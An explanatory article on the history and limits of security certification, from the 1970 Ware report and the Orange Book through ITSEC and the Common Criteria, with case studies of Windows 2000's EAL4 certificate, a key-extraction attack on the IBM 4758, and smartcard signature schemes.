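# Security certification against adaptive adversaries and the record of the Common Criteria

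## Certifying products against attackers: the idea and the first schemes

In security certification, an independent organisation examines a computer product and formally states that it resists certain kinds of attack. Governments have run certification schemes since the 1980s, at first for computers that held military secrets and later for firewalls, smartcards, printers and electronic signature devices. The main scheme today is the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) in use since the late 1990s. As with the approval of lifts or aircraft parts, somebody writes down requirements, tests the product against them and issues a certificate. Security differs from those fields in that the people who cause the failures can read the requirements, buy the product and practise on it.

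### Fixed hazards and adaptive adversaries

An engineer tests a steel beam by loading it with more weight than it will ever carry in the building. The test doesn't affect how much snow later lies on the roof, and decades of weather records give a fair idea of the worst winter to expect. The beam will weaken as it corrodes, but engineers know roughly how fast that happens.

A lock's certificate can go out of date as attackers' tools improve. *System Evaluation and Assurance* (2008), by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, describes how insurers' laboratories approve burglar alarms and locks. An evaluator with a fixed budget, perhaps two weeks of one person's time or $15,000, looks for flaws and writes a report. The laboratory then approves the device, rejects it or demands changes. It may require a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes but set no requirement for bumping,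 in which a burglar inserts a specially cut key and knocks it so that the pins jump. Bumping tools later improved until they were a serious threat. A lock certified ten years ago might now be easy to bump, because the standard is out of date. Better picks might also open it in two or three minutes, in which case the test result is out of date too.

The lock has not changed over those ten years, but burglars have learned better ways to attack it. Anderson's later version of the chapter, *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), adds the example of bank vaults that laboratories certified to hold out for ten minutes and that a modern angle grinder or burning bar opens in much less. Insurance laboratories in Germany have been prepared to withdraw certificates as attacks improved, but those in the United States have been reluctant, perhaps because they fear lawsuits.

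An adaptive adversary is an attacker who studies a defence and chooses the next attack accordingly. If one input in a billion makes a program fail, and inputs arrive by chance, the owner can probably tolerate the failures. But an attacker who finds that input can send it every time. Passing a test shows that the product withstood what the testers knew how to try at the time. How long that result stays informative depends on what other people discover afterwards, which cannot be predicted from a table as corrosion can.

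### Terms and parties

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product's design, code or configuration that lets an attacker do something the product should prevent. Assurance is justified confidence that a system will not fail in a stated way. The type of failure has to be stated because a payment card may be well defended against a thief who guesses codes but badly defended against one who has a laboratory. Evaluation is gathering evidence on whether a product meets a set target, and certification is an authority's formal decision based on that evidence. Under the Common Criteria, authorities certify products. American defence agencies once used the words differently. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) explains that they evaluated products but certified whole installed systems, including their buildings, staff and procedures.

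Assurance is also separate from functionality, meaning the protective features a user can see. The Council's committee compared two painted picnic tables of the same size, one built of pressure-treated timber and the other of untreated timber. They seat the same number of people, and nobody can tell by looking which will rot. The committee also described two identical programs, one written by people with top-secret clearances who documented every step, and the other by people who had no clearances and documented nothing. An evaluator would rate the first program higher, although the second is no less secure. An assurance rating measures the evidence for a product's security, and that evidence can be good or bad regardless of how secure the product is.

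Certification involves four parties. The vendor makes the product and wants to sell it. The evaluation laboratory examines it. The certification body, often a government agency, checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The relying party bears the loss if the product fails, and usually cannot judge the product. Ross Anderson cites an 1853 book on locksmithing that defended publishing the trade's secrets because burglars already knew them and only the locksmiths' customers did not.

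In the simplest arrangement, the party that relies on the results runs the tests. American insurers, worried about fires from electric lightbulbs, set up a joint laboratory in 1894. It became Underwriters' Laboratories and began approving security products in 1913. The insurers paid for many of the fires and burglaries, so they had some reason to want honest results. In the first government schemes for computers, the relying party also ran the tests.

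### The Ware report

The old rule for protecting a computer that held military secrets was to lock it in a room and control who went in. This no longer worked with time-sharing, which let many people use one machine at once from terminals that could be miles away, including people with no clearance for what others stored on it. In October 1967 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency organised a task force on the problem under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Its findings appeared in 1970 as the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, usually called the Ware report. The Pentagon classified it because, as Ware later explained, the task force included so many officials that readers would have taken the report for government policy. The agency declassified it in 1975.

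The task force concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which every user had clearance and every terminal and line had physical protection, but not an open one. It wanted both kinds certified, and defined certification as measuring, testing and evaluating how well the security controls worked. Certifiers would examine the design, then each installation, and then the system again at intervals and after any malfunction, repair or modification. The task force even thought some level of recertification was conceivable at the start of every shift. It wanted design certifiers to come from outside both the design team and the agency using the machine, and some tests to be unannounced.

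These recommendations treat failure in two ways. In the first, certifiers assess a system as an engineer would assess a beam or a valve. They list every piece of hardware and software with a security function, estimate the probability that each will fail, and combine the figures into an overall probability that secrets leak. The second came from experience with time-sharing. The task force wrote that users of even the best designs find ways of chaining together actions that the designers had not foreseen, sometimes with disastrous results. Certification therefore had to include a phase in which competent outsiders deliberately tried to break in. The two approaches are hard to combine because a chain of permitted actions can leak secrets without any component failing. The overall probability leaves out such a chain, even though an attacker could use it at any time.

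Certification schemes from the Common Criteria to those for bank cards descend at least partly from this report, according to *How Certification Systems Fail*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper from Cambridge's security researchers.

### The case against penetrate and patch

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James Anderson, 1972) set out the conclusions of a panel that the US Air Force had asked for a research plan. Anderson had also served on Ware's technical panel. The Air Force panel started from a malicious user, somebody with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the operating system. Commercial designers had dismissed such a user as unrealistic. They assumed that violations would be accidents and built their controls to contain them.

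The usual check at the time was to have a "tiger team" of specialists try to break in, and then to repair the holes they found. Security engineers later named this practice "penetrate and patch". Anderson's panel called patching futile for systems that had to keep several levels of secrets apart. The panel knew of no tiger team that had ever failed. Even if one did fail, the system's security would still be unknown, because the outcome depended heavily on who was on the team.

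The panel estimated the costs of attack and defence. Breaking into an ordinary commercial system took one person a month or less and cost under $3,000. Spending $500,000 to repair every known flaw would raise the attacker's cost only to about $8,000. Rewriting selected parts of the operating system, for $1.5 million to $2.5 million, would raise it to between $100,000 and $250,000. The panel described attacks as "blocked" only after a complete redesign, which would cost $10 million or more for each type of system.

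These were estimates from a panel that wanted money for the redesign, and "blocked" was a forecast about a machine that nobody had built. The panel also reported an actual case, which is stronger evidence. After a successful break-in, the user and the manufacturer of a large system made more than 250 changes to its operating system, spending ten to fifteen person-years over six months. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of effort.

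The panel's alternative was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to reach any data, program or device against a list of what the user may do. It had to be tamperproof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The software part of such a mechanism is a security kernel. Anderson applied these conditions to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell machine, to show what they ruled out. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but much of the operating system ran with this protection switched off. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. It was not tamperproof either, since several teams had already broken into it.

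The third condition addresses adaptive adversaries by limiting how much code must be examined. Nobody can list everything future attackers will try, but if the code that enforces the rules is small enough, an analyst may be able to show that no sequence of requests gets past it, including sequences that testers would not have thought to try.

### The Air Force breaks into Multics

Multics was the natural place to try these ideas because MIT, Bell Laboratories and General Electric had designed the time-sharing system with protection in mind. Van Vleck recalls in *B2 Security Evaluation* that it reached customers in the early 1970s with many security features. James Anderson's panel counted it among the best starting points for a secure system. The Air Force wanted to know whether a single Multics machine at its data centre could hold both Secret and Top Secret material.

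Two Air Force officers, Major Roger Schell, who had managed Anderson's study, and Second Lieutenant Paul Karger, tried to break into Multics. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) reports their work from March 1972 to June 1973. They attacked Multics on the Honeywell 645 computer and had preliminary results from its successor, the 6180, which checked in hardware much of what the 645 had left to software. They found significant vulnerabilities, and MIT's own staff were finding them too. Saltzer (1974) sent colleagues *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which covered holes that people had reported and that MIT had verified but not yet fixed on its own machine.

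In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) wrote that the individual flaws mattered much less than their demonstration of subversion. An attacker who gets in once can plant a trap door, a hidden entrance in the protection software itself, and use it from then on. James Anderson had written in 1972 that there was no evidence of anyone planting trap doors in commercial systems and no technical obstacle to doing so. Subversion makes penetrate and patch even less effective, because fixing the hole the attacker came through leaves the trap door in place, and testers looking for programmers' mistakes have no particular reason to find deliberately hidden code.

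Karger and Schell judged Multics more secure than its contemporaries and, in 2002, than the systems then on sale. It went into service in a fairly benign setting with the improvements they suggested. But they argued that even a careful design by capable people who cared about protection had holes that two officers could find, and that the remedy was structural.

### The Orange Book

In 1983 the US Department of Defense turned this reasoning into a grading system, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The department revised the criteria in December 1985. Staff of the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), compared products with the criteria and assigned each to a class. They completed the first evaluation in 1984.

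Readers need a few terms to follow the classes. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that the security rules depend on. Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who may read it. Under mandatory access control, the system attaches labels such as Secret to all data and enforces them whatever the owner wants. Under the usual rules, which came from the Bell–LaPadula model, nobody may read material above their clearance and no program may copy material to a lower level. A covert channel is a way to get information past those rules through something not meant to carry messages, such as how busy a shared disk is.

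| Class | What the system does | What the evaluators want to see |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Separates users from one another's data; assumes that they cooperate and make mistakes | Credible access controls, and little more |
| C2 | Adds individual logins, audit records and isolation of resources | A carefully configured commercial system |
| B1 | Adds labels and mandatory access control | An informal statement of the security policy; removal of every flaw that testing reveals |
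| B2 | Extends both kinds of control to everything in the system; adds a trusted path between the user and the trusted computing base | A formal model of the policy, a clearly structured trusted computing base, analysis of covert channels, penetration tests |
| B3 | Checks every access, resists tampering, raises alarms as events happen | A trusted computing base without any code that security does not need, small enough to analyse and test |
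| A1 | The same as B3 | A formal specification of the design, a proof that it matches the policy model, and secure delivery to each site |

A system that failed to reach any of these got a D. Ross Anderson writes in *System Evaluation and Assurance* that people regarded C1 as equal to no protection. The conditions for B3 restate James Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor. A1 requires the same features as B3, so the vendor's extra effort goes entirely into evidence. Richard Smith, who worked on a system intended for A1, summarizes the classes similarly in *TCSEC* (2013): C2 is mostly about features, B1 adds mandatory control but still has limited concern for assurance, and from B2 upwards assurance becomes steadily more important and more difficult.

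The class determined what a customer could do with the machine. A B3 system, for instance, could hold Unclassified, Confidential and Secret material together, or Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, but not all four.

Penetration testing played a subordinate role in this scheme, from B2 upwards. The National Research Council explained that the interfaces of real systems are too complex to test exhaustively, so testing can add to an evaluator's confidence but cannot alone justify a rating. Ideally, a chain of computer-checked proofs would have run from the policy through the design and the program text to the machine code. The tools of the time could not produce such a chain, and even at A1 the proofs stopped at the design. For the remaining steps, evaluators relied on documents, controlled development and the trustworthiness of the programmers as indirect evidence.

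### Two or three years for a rating

An Orange Book evaluation began when a government user wanted a certain product. The NSA assigned staff to examine the design, documents and tests for the relevant class. This took two or three years, which Ross Anderson attributes to ordinary civil-service caution. If the product passed, it joined the list of evaluated products that agencies could buy. The taxpayer paid for the evaluators' time, but the vendor first had to produce the mandatory controls, the design documents and, for the top class, the proofs.

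Smith's project, LOCK, shows how much work that could be. It was a government-funded attempt by Secure Computing to build a system that exceeded the A1 standard. The developers wrote the system requirements and then described the design in a structured format. They translated that description and the security policy into a formal language called Gypsy, and a proof-checking program verified that the design and policy agreed. People then compared the design with the program line by line to make sure that neither contained anything missing from the other, and ordinary debugging and testing followed. Whenever a check exposed a flaw, the developers corrected every affected document and repeated the analyses. The trusted computing base alone took 211,000 hours of labour, or roughly a hundred working years.

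The NSA used the resulting product, a guard that passed e-mail between classified and less classified networks, but the A1 evaluation was never finished. Smith says that the developers expected the agency to pay for the evaluation and that it was not institutionally prepared to do so. The software was also hard to move to newer hardware, and the agency did not want to repeat the work. Over 90 days, the team's testers found far more flaws in the mail guard than its assurance specialists did. Smith concluded that formal analysis, like a dog trained to sniff for drugs, is good at finding what it looks for. The comparison does not refute the case for proving the kernel, because it counted flaws of every kind and a policy proof would not cover most of them, but it does show that much of a working product lies outside the part that can be proved.

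### What the ratings produced

The Department of Defense believed that secure computers were expensive because their market was small. It hoped that a common standard would lead manufacturers to build protection into everything they sold, which would bring prices down. But evaluation took so long that a product was usually one or two generations behind what the vendor's other customers were buying by the time it was rated. Commercial buyers would not take it, so the defence market stayed small and prices stayed high.

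Technology also changed faster than the criteria. The National Research Council reported in 1991 that none of the computers the Center had rated included network software in the evaluated product, although many of them were going to be on networks. Connecting one to a network formally voided its rating and added unexamined code on which security depended. In the best-known example, Microsoft obtained a C2 rating for Windows NT, but Schneier (2001) pointed out in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* that the rating applied only to a machine with no network connection and no removable media. Ross Anderson describes it as limited to diskless workstations. Either way, few offices ran Windows NT like that, so the rating gave them almost no information about the security of their own machines. A panellist quoted in the National Research Council's *Summary of a Workshop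 on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) said of C2 ratings in general that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't."

At the other end of the scale, Digital Equipment Corporation spent much of the 1980s building an A1 security kernel for its VAX minicomputers. The kernel ran ordinary operating systems in separate virtual machines, a design that James Anderson's panel had suggested in 1972. Customers were testing working systems when Digital cancelled the product in 1990, before selling any. Steven Lipner, a member of Anderson's panel, led the project. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) attributes the decline of the scheme to evaluations that took too much of vendors' time and money and stressed features that customers did not value. Vendors lost interest, and Smith's chart of all government evaluations up to 2006 shows that only a small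 share were done under the Orange Book.

The scheme's defenders dispute that it failed technically, but not that it failed commercially. At a conference panel in 2013, Schell said that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch, and gave as examples BLACKER (an encryption system for defence networks) and the evaluated version of Multics. He and some NSA veterans said that at least one Multics machine at the agency had run for twenty years without patches. Smith, who was on the panel, was not persuaded. The Multics systems he had used did receive fixes, and nobody offered evidence that the unpatched machine had stayed secure. When he showed Schell his statistics from LOCK, Schell replied that LOCK could not have followed the A1 process correctly. Smith rejects this and notes that Schell had no documents to support the comparison.

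The defenders are probably right that the upper classes led to stronger designs. Removing needless code from the part that enforces the rules, and making every access pass through that part, prevents whole kinds of attack, and Karger and Schell could fairly ask in 2002 why so few commercial systems had done it. The twenty years without a known break-in are weaker evidence, because a machine inside the NSA has few users, all of them cleared, and is exposed to few of the attackers who would test it. By the rule that James Anderson applied to tiger teams in 1972, the absence of a known break-in doesn't show whether the machine is secure.

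### ITSEC and the merger into the Common Criteria

European governments wanted a different scheme because the National Computer Security Center declined to evaluate foreign vendors' products, and because European defence contractors, who already faced larger American competitors, needed separate approvals in Britain, France and Germany. Those three countries and the Netherlands drafted joint criteria in 1990, received hundreds of comments, and published the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria, or ITSEC, in 1991.

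ITSEC graded a product's security features separately from the evidence that they worked, which the Orange Book had combined in one rating. The grades for evidence ran from E0 to E6. At E1 the vendor needed test results, at E3 it also provided the detailed design and source code, at E4 the product underwent a rigorous vulnerability analysis, and at E6 the vendor supplied formal models. Separate grades suited products that were not military operating systems. But the National Research Council noted that the 1990 draft did not require vendors to gather the security-relevant parts of the system into a trusted computing base. The small kernel, which had been the Orange Book's answer to attackers whose methods no one could predict, became optional.

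The other change was that, for all but the highest levels, vendors chose and paid a government-licensed commercial laboratory to evaluate their products. Ross Anderson calls this innovation pernicious because it rewarded laboratories for being easy on their customers.

By then the Americans were ready to give up their own scheme. The Orange Book had not made buying computers any easier, and contractors hated paying for separate evaluations in the United States, Canada and Europe. The Soviet Union had collapsed, military budgets were falling, and it was unclear who the capable future attackers would be. The governments agreed to replace their national criteria with a single standard, the Common Criteria, and did most of the work in 1994 and 1995. The new standard followed the European model. Licensed laboratories carry out all but the highest evaluations at the vendor's expense, and participating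 countries are supposed to recognise one another's certificates, though any of them may refuse one on national security grounds.

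## How a Common Criteria evaluation works and what it leaves out

Suppose a company makes a firewall, a device that sits between an office network and the internet and blocks traffic that breaks the office's rules. A government agency wants to buy it but may only buy certified products, so the company hires a licensed laboratory to evaluate the firewall under the Common Criteria. Before the laboratory starts work, the company makes most of the decisions that determine what the certificate will mean.

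### The boundary and the security target

The company first chooses the target of evaluation, which is what the laboratory will examine. Under Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022), the target can be a whole product, one part of a product or several products together. A firewall, for example, usually has a web page for its administrators and may have a link to the maker's cloud service. The company can include the traffic filter and the web page in the target and leave out the cloud link, which the laboratory then will not examine. The target also covers settings, so the installation guide for the certified firewall may permit only one configuration even if the ordinary manual allows hundreds. The standard forbids presenting the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole product.

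The company then writes the security target, which states what the firewall protects, against whom and under what conditions. It begins with a list of threats, the rules of the customer's organisation and assumptions about where the firewall will run. The company might assume that the firewall stands in a locked room and that its administrators are competent and honest. Evaluators treat these assumptions as true, and "they are not tested in any way." The company may not assume anything about the firewall itself, and evaluators can object to an assumption that is unrealistic for that type of product. But the standard treats the security problem as an axiom, so the evaluation does not cover how the company arrived at its list of threats.

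The security target then divides the job of countering the threats between the firewall and its surroundings. The company restates the firewall's share as security functional requirements, which it picks from a catalogue in Part 2 and completes with its own details. One might require the firewall to compare every packet with the rule list, and another to record each change an administrator makes. The company also picks security assurance requirements from Part 3, which set what evidence the laboratory will examine and how closely. If the firewall meets its functional requirements and its surroundings do their share, together they should defeat the listed threats. The laboratory checks only the firewall's share, because the standard suits products better than offices and staff, and because checking everything might cost too much.

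The functional requirements also determine what counts as a vulnerability, which Part 1 defines as a weakness that somebody can use to violate those requirements. If none of them concerns the cloud link, a weakness in the link is not a vulnerability of the certified firewall, even if attackers use it to get into the office network. When somebody finds a new flaw after certification, the vendor can repair the product or rewrite the security target to exclude the flaw from its scope. Either change may invalidate the old results, so the vendor needs a re-evaluation to keep the assurance.

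### Protection profiles

The company can start from a protection profile instead of writing all of this itself. A protection profile is a ready-made set of threats, assumptions and requirements for a type of product. Customers, governments or technical groups write it, and any vendor can use it. A vendor can also add modules to a base profile. A firewall maker, for instance, might add a firewall module to a base profile for network devices. The base profile might assume that the device need not protect the traffic passing through it, and the module can turn that assumption into a threat that the product has to counter.

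The people who write a profile decide how closely a security target must follow it. Under exact conformance, the target must contain the profile's requirements and may add only options the profile offers. Under strict conformance, the vendor may add other requirements. Under demonstrable conformance, the loosest of the three, the vendor may word the requirements differently if it can show that its version achieves at least as much.

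Buyers can compare two firewalls fairly easily if both follow the same profile. If each maker wrote its own security target, the products may have the same grade but little else in common. The standard leaves profiles optional, and for years many vendors did without them. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, wrote that profiles had not caught on as most people involved had probably expected, partly because writing them took independent groups so much time and effort.

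### The laboratory and the certification body

The laboratory's evaluators first check that the security target is consistent and that its requirements and assumptions together would deal with the listed threats. They then examine the firewall, for which they need working samples, the design documents, the vendor's test results and, at the higher levels, source code. They follow a 471-page manual, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

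The evaluators read the description of the interfaces through which the firewall receives data or commands, and compare the design with the functional requirements. They install the firewall using the customer's guide to check whether the instructions produce the certified configuration. They repeat a sample of the vendor's tests and add their own, then look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. From EAL3 upwards, they also examine how the vendor protects its development site, because an attacker could insert code into the firewall there instead of attacking it later. They raise problems and unclear points in observation reports.

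The laboratory records all this in an evaluation technical report. Its verdict covers only whether there is the specified level of assurance that the firewall meets its functional requirements. The verdict is positive only if the firewall has met every assurance requirement.

The certification body then reviews the laboratory's work. The standard leaves this step to each country's scheme and sets no rules for judging the evaluators' competence. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) describes an example from the American scheme. Microsoft sponsored the evaluation, and Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a contractor with a licensed laboratory, carried it out and ran the tests. Reviewers from the Aerospace Corporation supervised and checked the work for the government. They took part in team meetings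 and read successive drafts of the security target, the test plans and selected evidence.

If the review goes well, the certification body issues the certificate, usually with a public report, and adds the product to a catalogue. BSI, Germany's federal information security office, has printed on its certificates that they apply only to the specific version and release of the product, in its evaluated configuration, and only together with the complete report. But catalogues often list a product by its commercial name even when the laboratory examined only part of it, and Part 1 warns readers not to conclude from a listing that the laboratory evaluated the whole product.

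### What the seven levels measure

The best-known part of a certificate is its evaluation assurance level, or EAL. Each level is a standard bundle of assurance requirements, and Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) sets out all seven.

| Level | Official name | What evaluators examine beyond the level below | Attacker they try to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | A short security target, the interface description, the manuals and publicly known weaknesses; some independent tests. The vendor need not help. | Basic |
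| EAL2 | Structurally tested | A full security target, a basic design, evidence of the vendor's own tests, secure delivery | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage, controls at the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A complete interface description, a design broken down into modules, some of the source code | Enhanced-basic |
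| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a structured notation, a well-structured program | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security rules, a layered and simple design | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Formal evidence that the levels of description agree, repetition of all the vendor's tests | High |

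The attacker grades come from a points score for the time, skill and equipment an attack needs. Commercial buyers mostly see the lower half of the table. According to Part 5, EAL4 is the highest level a vendor is likely to reach economically with an existing product line, and EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits extensive formal analysis.

An EAL grades the evidence for the claims in the security target, and those claims may be modest. Jonathan Shapiro, an operating-system researcher at Johns Hopkins University, gave a deliberately silly example in which a customer needs a program that always paints the screen black. A vendor could build one that reliably paints the screen red and get it certified at EAL4. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro concluded that an EAL means nothing useful to a buyer who does not know the requirements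 behind it. He added that if two products meet the same profile and the profile suits the buyer, the one with the higher level is better.

A higher assurance level does not always require evaluators to imitate a more capable attacker. The attacker's capability is the same at EAL3 as at EAL2, and the same at EAL7 as at EAL6. A vendor that moves from EAL2 to EAL3 adds documents, test coverage and protection for its development site, all of which may well reduce the number of flaws.

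Vendors may also add single requirements to a level, which people then write with a plus sign, so two EAL4+ products may have met different requirements. Windows 2000 reached EAL4 with an added requirement that Microsoft have a systematic way of handling flaws after somebody reported them. One of the German certificates is for EAL4 with a much harder vulnerability analysis, officially labelled "highly resistant", which required the evaluators to search harder for flaws themselves.

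Part 5 of the Common Criteria requires independent tests at every level, including EAL1, and EAL4 has included a sample of the source code since before the Windows evaluation. In that evaluation, SAIC installed Windows 2000 in five configurations, ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on each, ran the manual tests, and wrote further tests for areas that it thought Microsoft had covered poorly. Some critics have nevertheless wrongly argued that the lower levels do not test products at all. The trade magazine article Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) stated that EAL1 to EAL4 require evaluation only of the development process and documents, and quoted Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training company, as saying, "You are testing the paperwork." Shapiro compared EAL4 to an audit in which the accountant checks that the papers are all there but never checks the numbers, and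 wrote that the evaluators need not examine the software at all.

The critics' complaint is fairer if it is about the balance between documentation and code. Up to EAL4, evaluators read a great deal of documentation but only part of the code, which in an operating system runs to many millions of lines. Supporters have exaggerated too. Microsoft's blog post *Windows Server 2003 and XP SP2 have achieved Common Criteria EAL4* quoted a white paper's claim that SAIC conducts "exhaustive testing at the source-code level", which EAL4 does not require.

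### Recognition between countries and its limits

Member countries accept one another's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. A member does not have to buy a product that another has certified, and it can still set its own requirements for sensitive uses.

The arrangement also limits the level of evaluation that members must recognise. The German certificate that BSI (2007) issued for a program called S-TRUST Sign-it carries the arrangement's mark "for components up to EAL4". The word "components" matters because vendors can add requirements one at a time. If a German laboratory carried out a harder vulnerability analysis than EAL4 demands, other members had to recognise it only as the EAL4 version. The extra work counted in Germany and in the countries of a separate European agreement, which recognised higher levels for smartcards and similar devices. The European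 Union has since replaced that agreement with a common scheme, the EUCC, which also uses the Common Criteria.

The ceiling probably influenced what vendors aimed for. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, a mailing-list discussion of the Windows certificate, Shapiro (2002) described a tendency to "grade inflation" among people who worked on evaluation, because they feared that customers would see assurance as impossibly difficult. Another message in the discussion linked the lack of international agreement above EAL4 to the NSA's failure to finish writing procedures for the higher levels, while its officials were urging everybody to seek higher assurance. That message is an outsider's admittedly cynical reading of motives, but a vendor in 2002 had little reason to pay for EAL5 if most foreign customers would treat the result as EAL4.

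### Collaborative profiles and new editions

By the early 2010s, governments wanted comparable results. Two laboratories could judge similar products differently at EAL4, and vendors had written many of the security targets to suit themselves. In 2014 the members of the recognition arrangement changed its terms. They would fully recognise an evaluation if it followed a collaborative protection profile, which an international group of vendors, laboratories and government experts writes for one type of product. They would recognise other certificates only up to EAL2, plus any requirement for handling reported flaws.

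A collaborative profile normally comes with a list of evaluation activities, the checks the laboratory must perform for each requirement. For the firewall, the list might specify which malformed packets the evaluators send and what they should see in the log. The company can no longer leave out an awkward threat, and laboratories in Canada and Japan should get the same result from the same device. Many of these profiles also require exact conformance, so the company cannot claim more than the profile contains or augment the level.

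Fixed tests are repeatable, but an adaptive adversary can learn them. Part 1 recognises part of this problem, noting that evaluators often have to balance repeatability against the current state of the art. A group can revise its profile when attackers invent a new attack, but its members have to agree on the text first. Until they do, a laboratory that follows the old list will keep passing firewalls that fail against the new attack. For ordinary network equipment, this approach may still be worthwhile, since the older arrangement gave buyers neither comparable results nor much protection against skilled attackers.

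The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria, the first major revision since 2017, brought these practices into the standard. It added exact conformance, a new Part 4 on how to write evaluation activities, and evaluations that examine some parts of a product more closely than others. It also moved the seven levels into a separate Part 5. According to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a summary by the evaluation laboratory atsec, certification bodies stopped accepting most new evaluations under the old version after June 2024. They accept new evaluations under the old version that use exact conformance until the end of 2026, and new evaluations that combine the 2022 edition with older profiles until the end of 2027.

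The 2022 text needed many corrections. Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025), which lists corrections and official interpretations, has 263 pages. A fifth edition followed in May 2026. The foreword to Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) mentions mainly revised terms, clearer rules for claiming conformance and corrected mistakes. In Part 3, ISO/IEC also restored a missing step in the requirement for formal security models. After these changes, the security target still sets the scope of an evaluation and the laboratory still works within it.

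### Windows 2000

In October 2002 Microsoft obtained its EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further patch. The evaluation used the National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which the agency had derived from C2, the Orange Book class that Windows NT had held. Windows NT's C2 rating had excluded networks. The new profile allowed them, but only if every computer the system communicated with was under the same management and security rules, so it did not cover a system connected to the internet.

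The profile's other assumptions were equally generous, namely that users would cooperate "in a benign environment" and that administrators would be neither careless nor hostile. The agency said the protection was suitable for a non-hostile and well-managed group of users, against inadvertent or casual attempts to get past security, but not against determined attempts by hostile and well-funded attackers. The profile listed no explicit threats, because the agency had derived all the requirements from an organisation's internal rules about who may see what. The profile required only EAL3, so Microsoft went one level further than it had to.

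Shapiro translated this for ordinary customers as "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail", and don't install software unless you trust its developer completely. The internet advice follows directly from the profile. The software advice is less well supported, because it rests on a sentence about malicious "system development", which may refer only to the people who build the operating system. Shapiro acknowledged that this was the most complete operating system profile standardised so far, and that the commercial Unix systems and Linux were no better in this respect. But he thought a stricter evaluation against such weak requirements would only have made customers more confident in an inadequate result.

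The American scheme also had to settle two disputes about what the profile required. The first concerned security logs. The profile listed two methods: recording everything and searching the log afterwards, or letting the administrator choose in advance which events to record. Windows 2000 offered only the first. A strict reading required both, but the scheme decided that the profile was meant to require either one, and that the standard's format had no way to express "or". That is plausible, although the profile's revision history shows that both methods were added in an earlier draft. In the second dispute, the profile required a way to check that the underlying machine worked correctly. Microsoft and SAIC argued that their target of evaluation included the hardware, so there was no underlying machine to check. After considerable discussion, the scheme agreed, so widening the target's boundary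 removed a requirement.

A buyer who read only the official report would have got a somewhat better impression than the profile supports. The report repeats the phrase "a relatively benign environment" but adds that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to bypass the controls, whereas the profile expects them to cooperate. The security target went beyond the profile in places, which may account for the difference, but the report does not explain it.

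### The IBM 4758

Windows 2000 had weak requirements, while the IBM 4758 had very strong ones that applied to only part of what its customers relied on. The 4758 was a small computer on a circuit board, in a sealed case that erased its secrets if anyone tried to open it. Banks used it to hold the keys that protect their customers' PINs. It was certified at the highest of four levels under FIPS 140, the scheme by which the American and Canadian governments validate cryptographic equipment. FIPS 140 is separate from the Common Criteria but defines a boundary around the product in much the same way.

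In 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, extracted keys from a 4758 without touching the case. They attacked the Common Cryptographic Architecture, the IBM program that banks ran on the device. They needed about 20 minutes of access, the access rights of one employee who was allowed to combine parts of keys, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. Using ordinary commands, they had the device create thousands of keys and encrypt the same known value under each. The circuit board then tried possible keys until its result matched any of the thousands, which takes far less time than searching for a particular key. Once they knew one key, they used other permitted commands to make the device export the others in a form they could read.

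The certificate remained accurate. It covered the case, the electronics and the basic software that loads other programs, and nobody had broken those. It did not cover IBM's banking program. The attack was the kind of chain of permitted actions that the Ware report had warned about, and it defeated a device whose physical protection was about as good as anyone could buy. The hardware evaluation still had value, since a thief who stole a 4758 could not simply drill into it. But keeping a bank's keys secret depended on the program as much as on the case.

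Part 1 of the Common Criteria now calls this arrangement a layered composition, in which one component runs on top of another. It warns that the upper component may depend on functions of the lower one that nobody evaluated. The warning would not have helped here, because the weakness was in the design of the upper component's own commands.

### Signature cards

A European directive of 1999 gave certain electronic signatures the same legal force as handwritten ones, and Germany's signature law required security certification of the equipment. The usual device was a smartcard. It holds a secret key that never leaves the chip, and it signs when the owner enters a PIN. Evaluators can examine such a card closely because it is small and has few functions. They check, for example, whether a thief could get the key out.

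The card has no screen, so the owner reads the document on a PC. The PC computes a short digest of the document and sends it to the card, which signs the digest. A malicious program on the PC can display a contract for 100 euros while it sends the digest of a contract for 10,000. It can also record the PIN and have the card sign hundreds of other documents in a short time. The card cannot check what was on the screen, and it still works exactly as certified. Evaluations of the cards excluded the PC and assumed that someone else would keep it secure.

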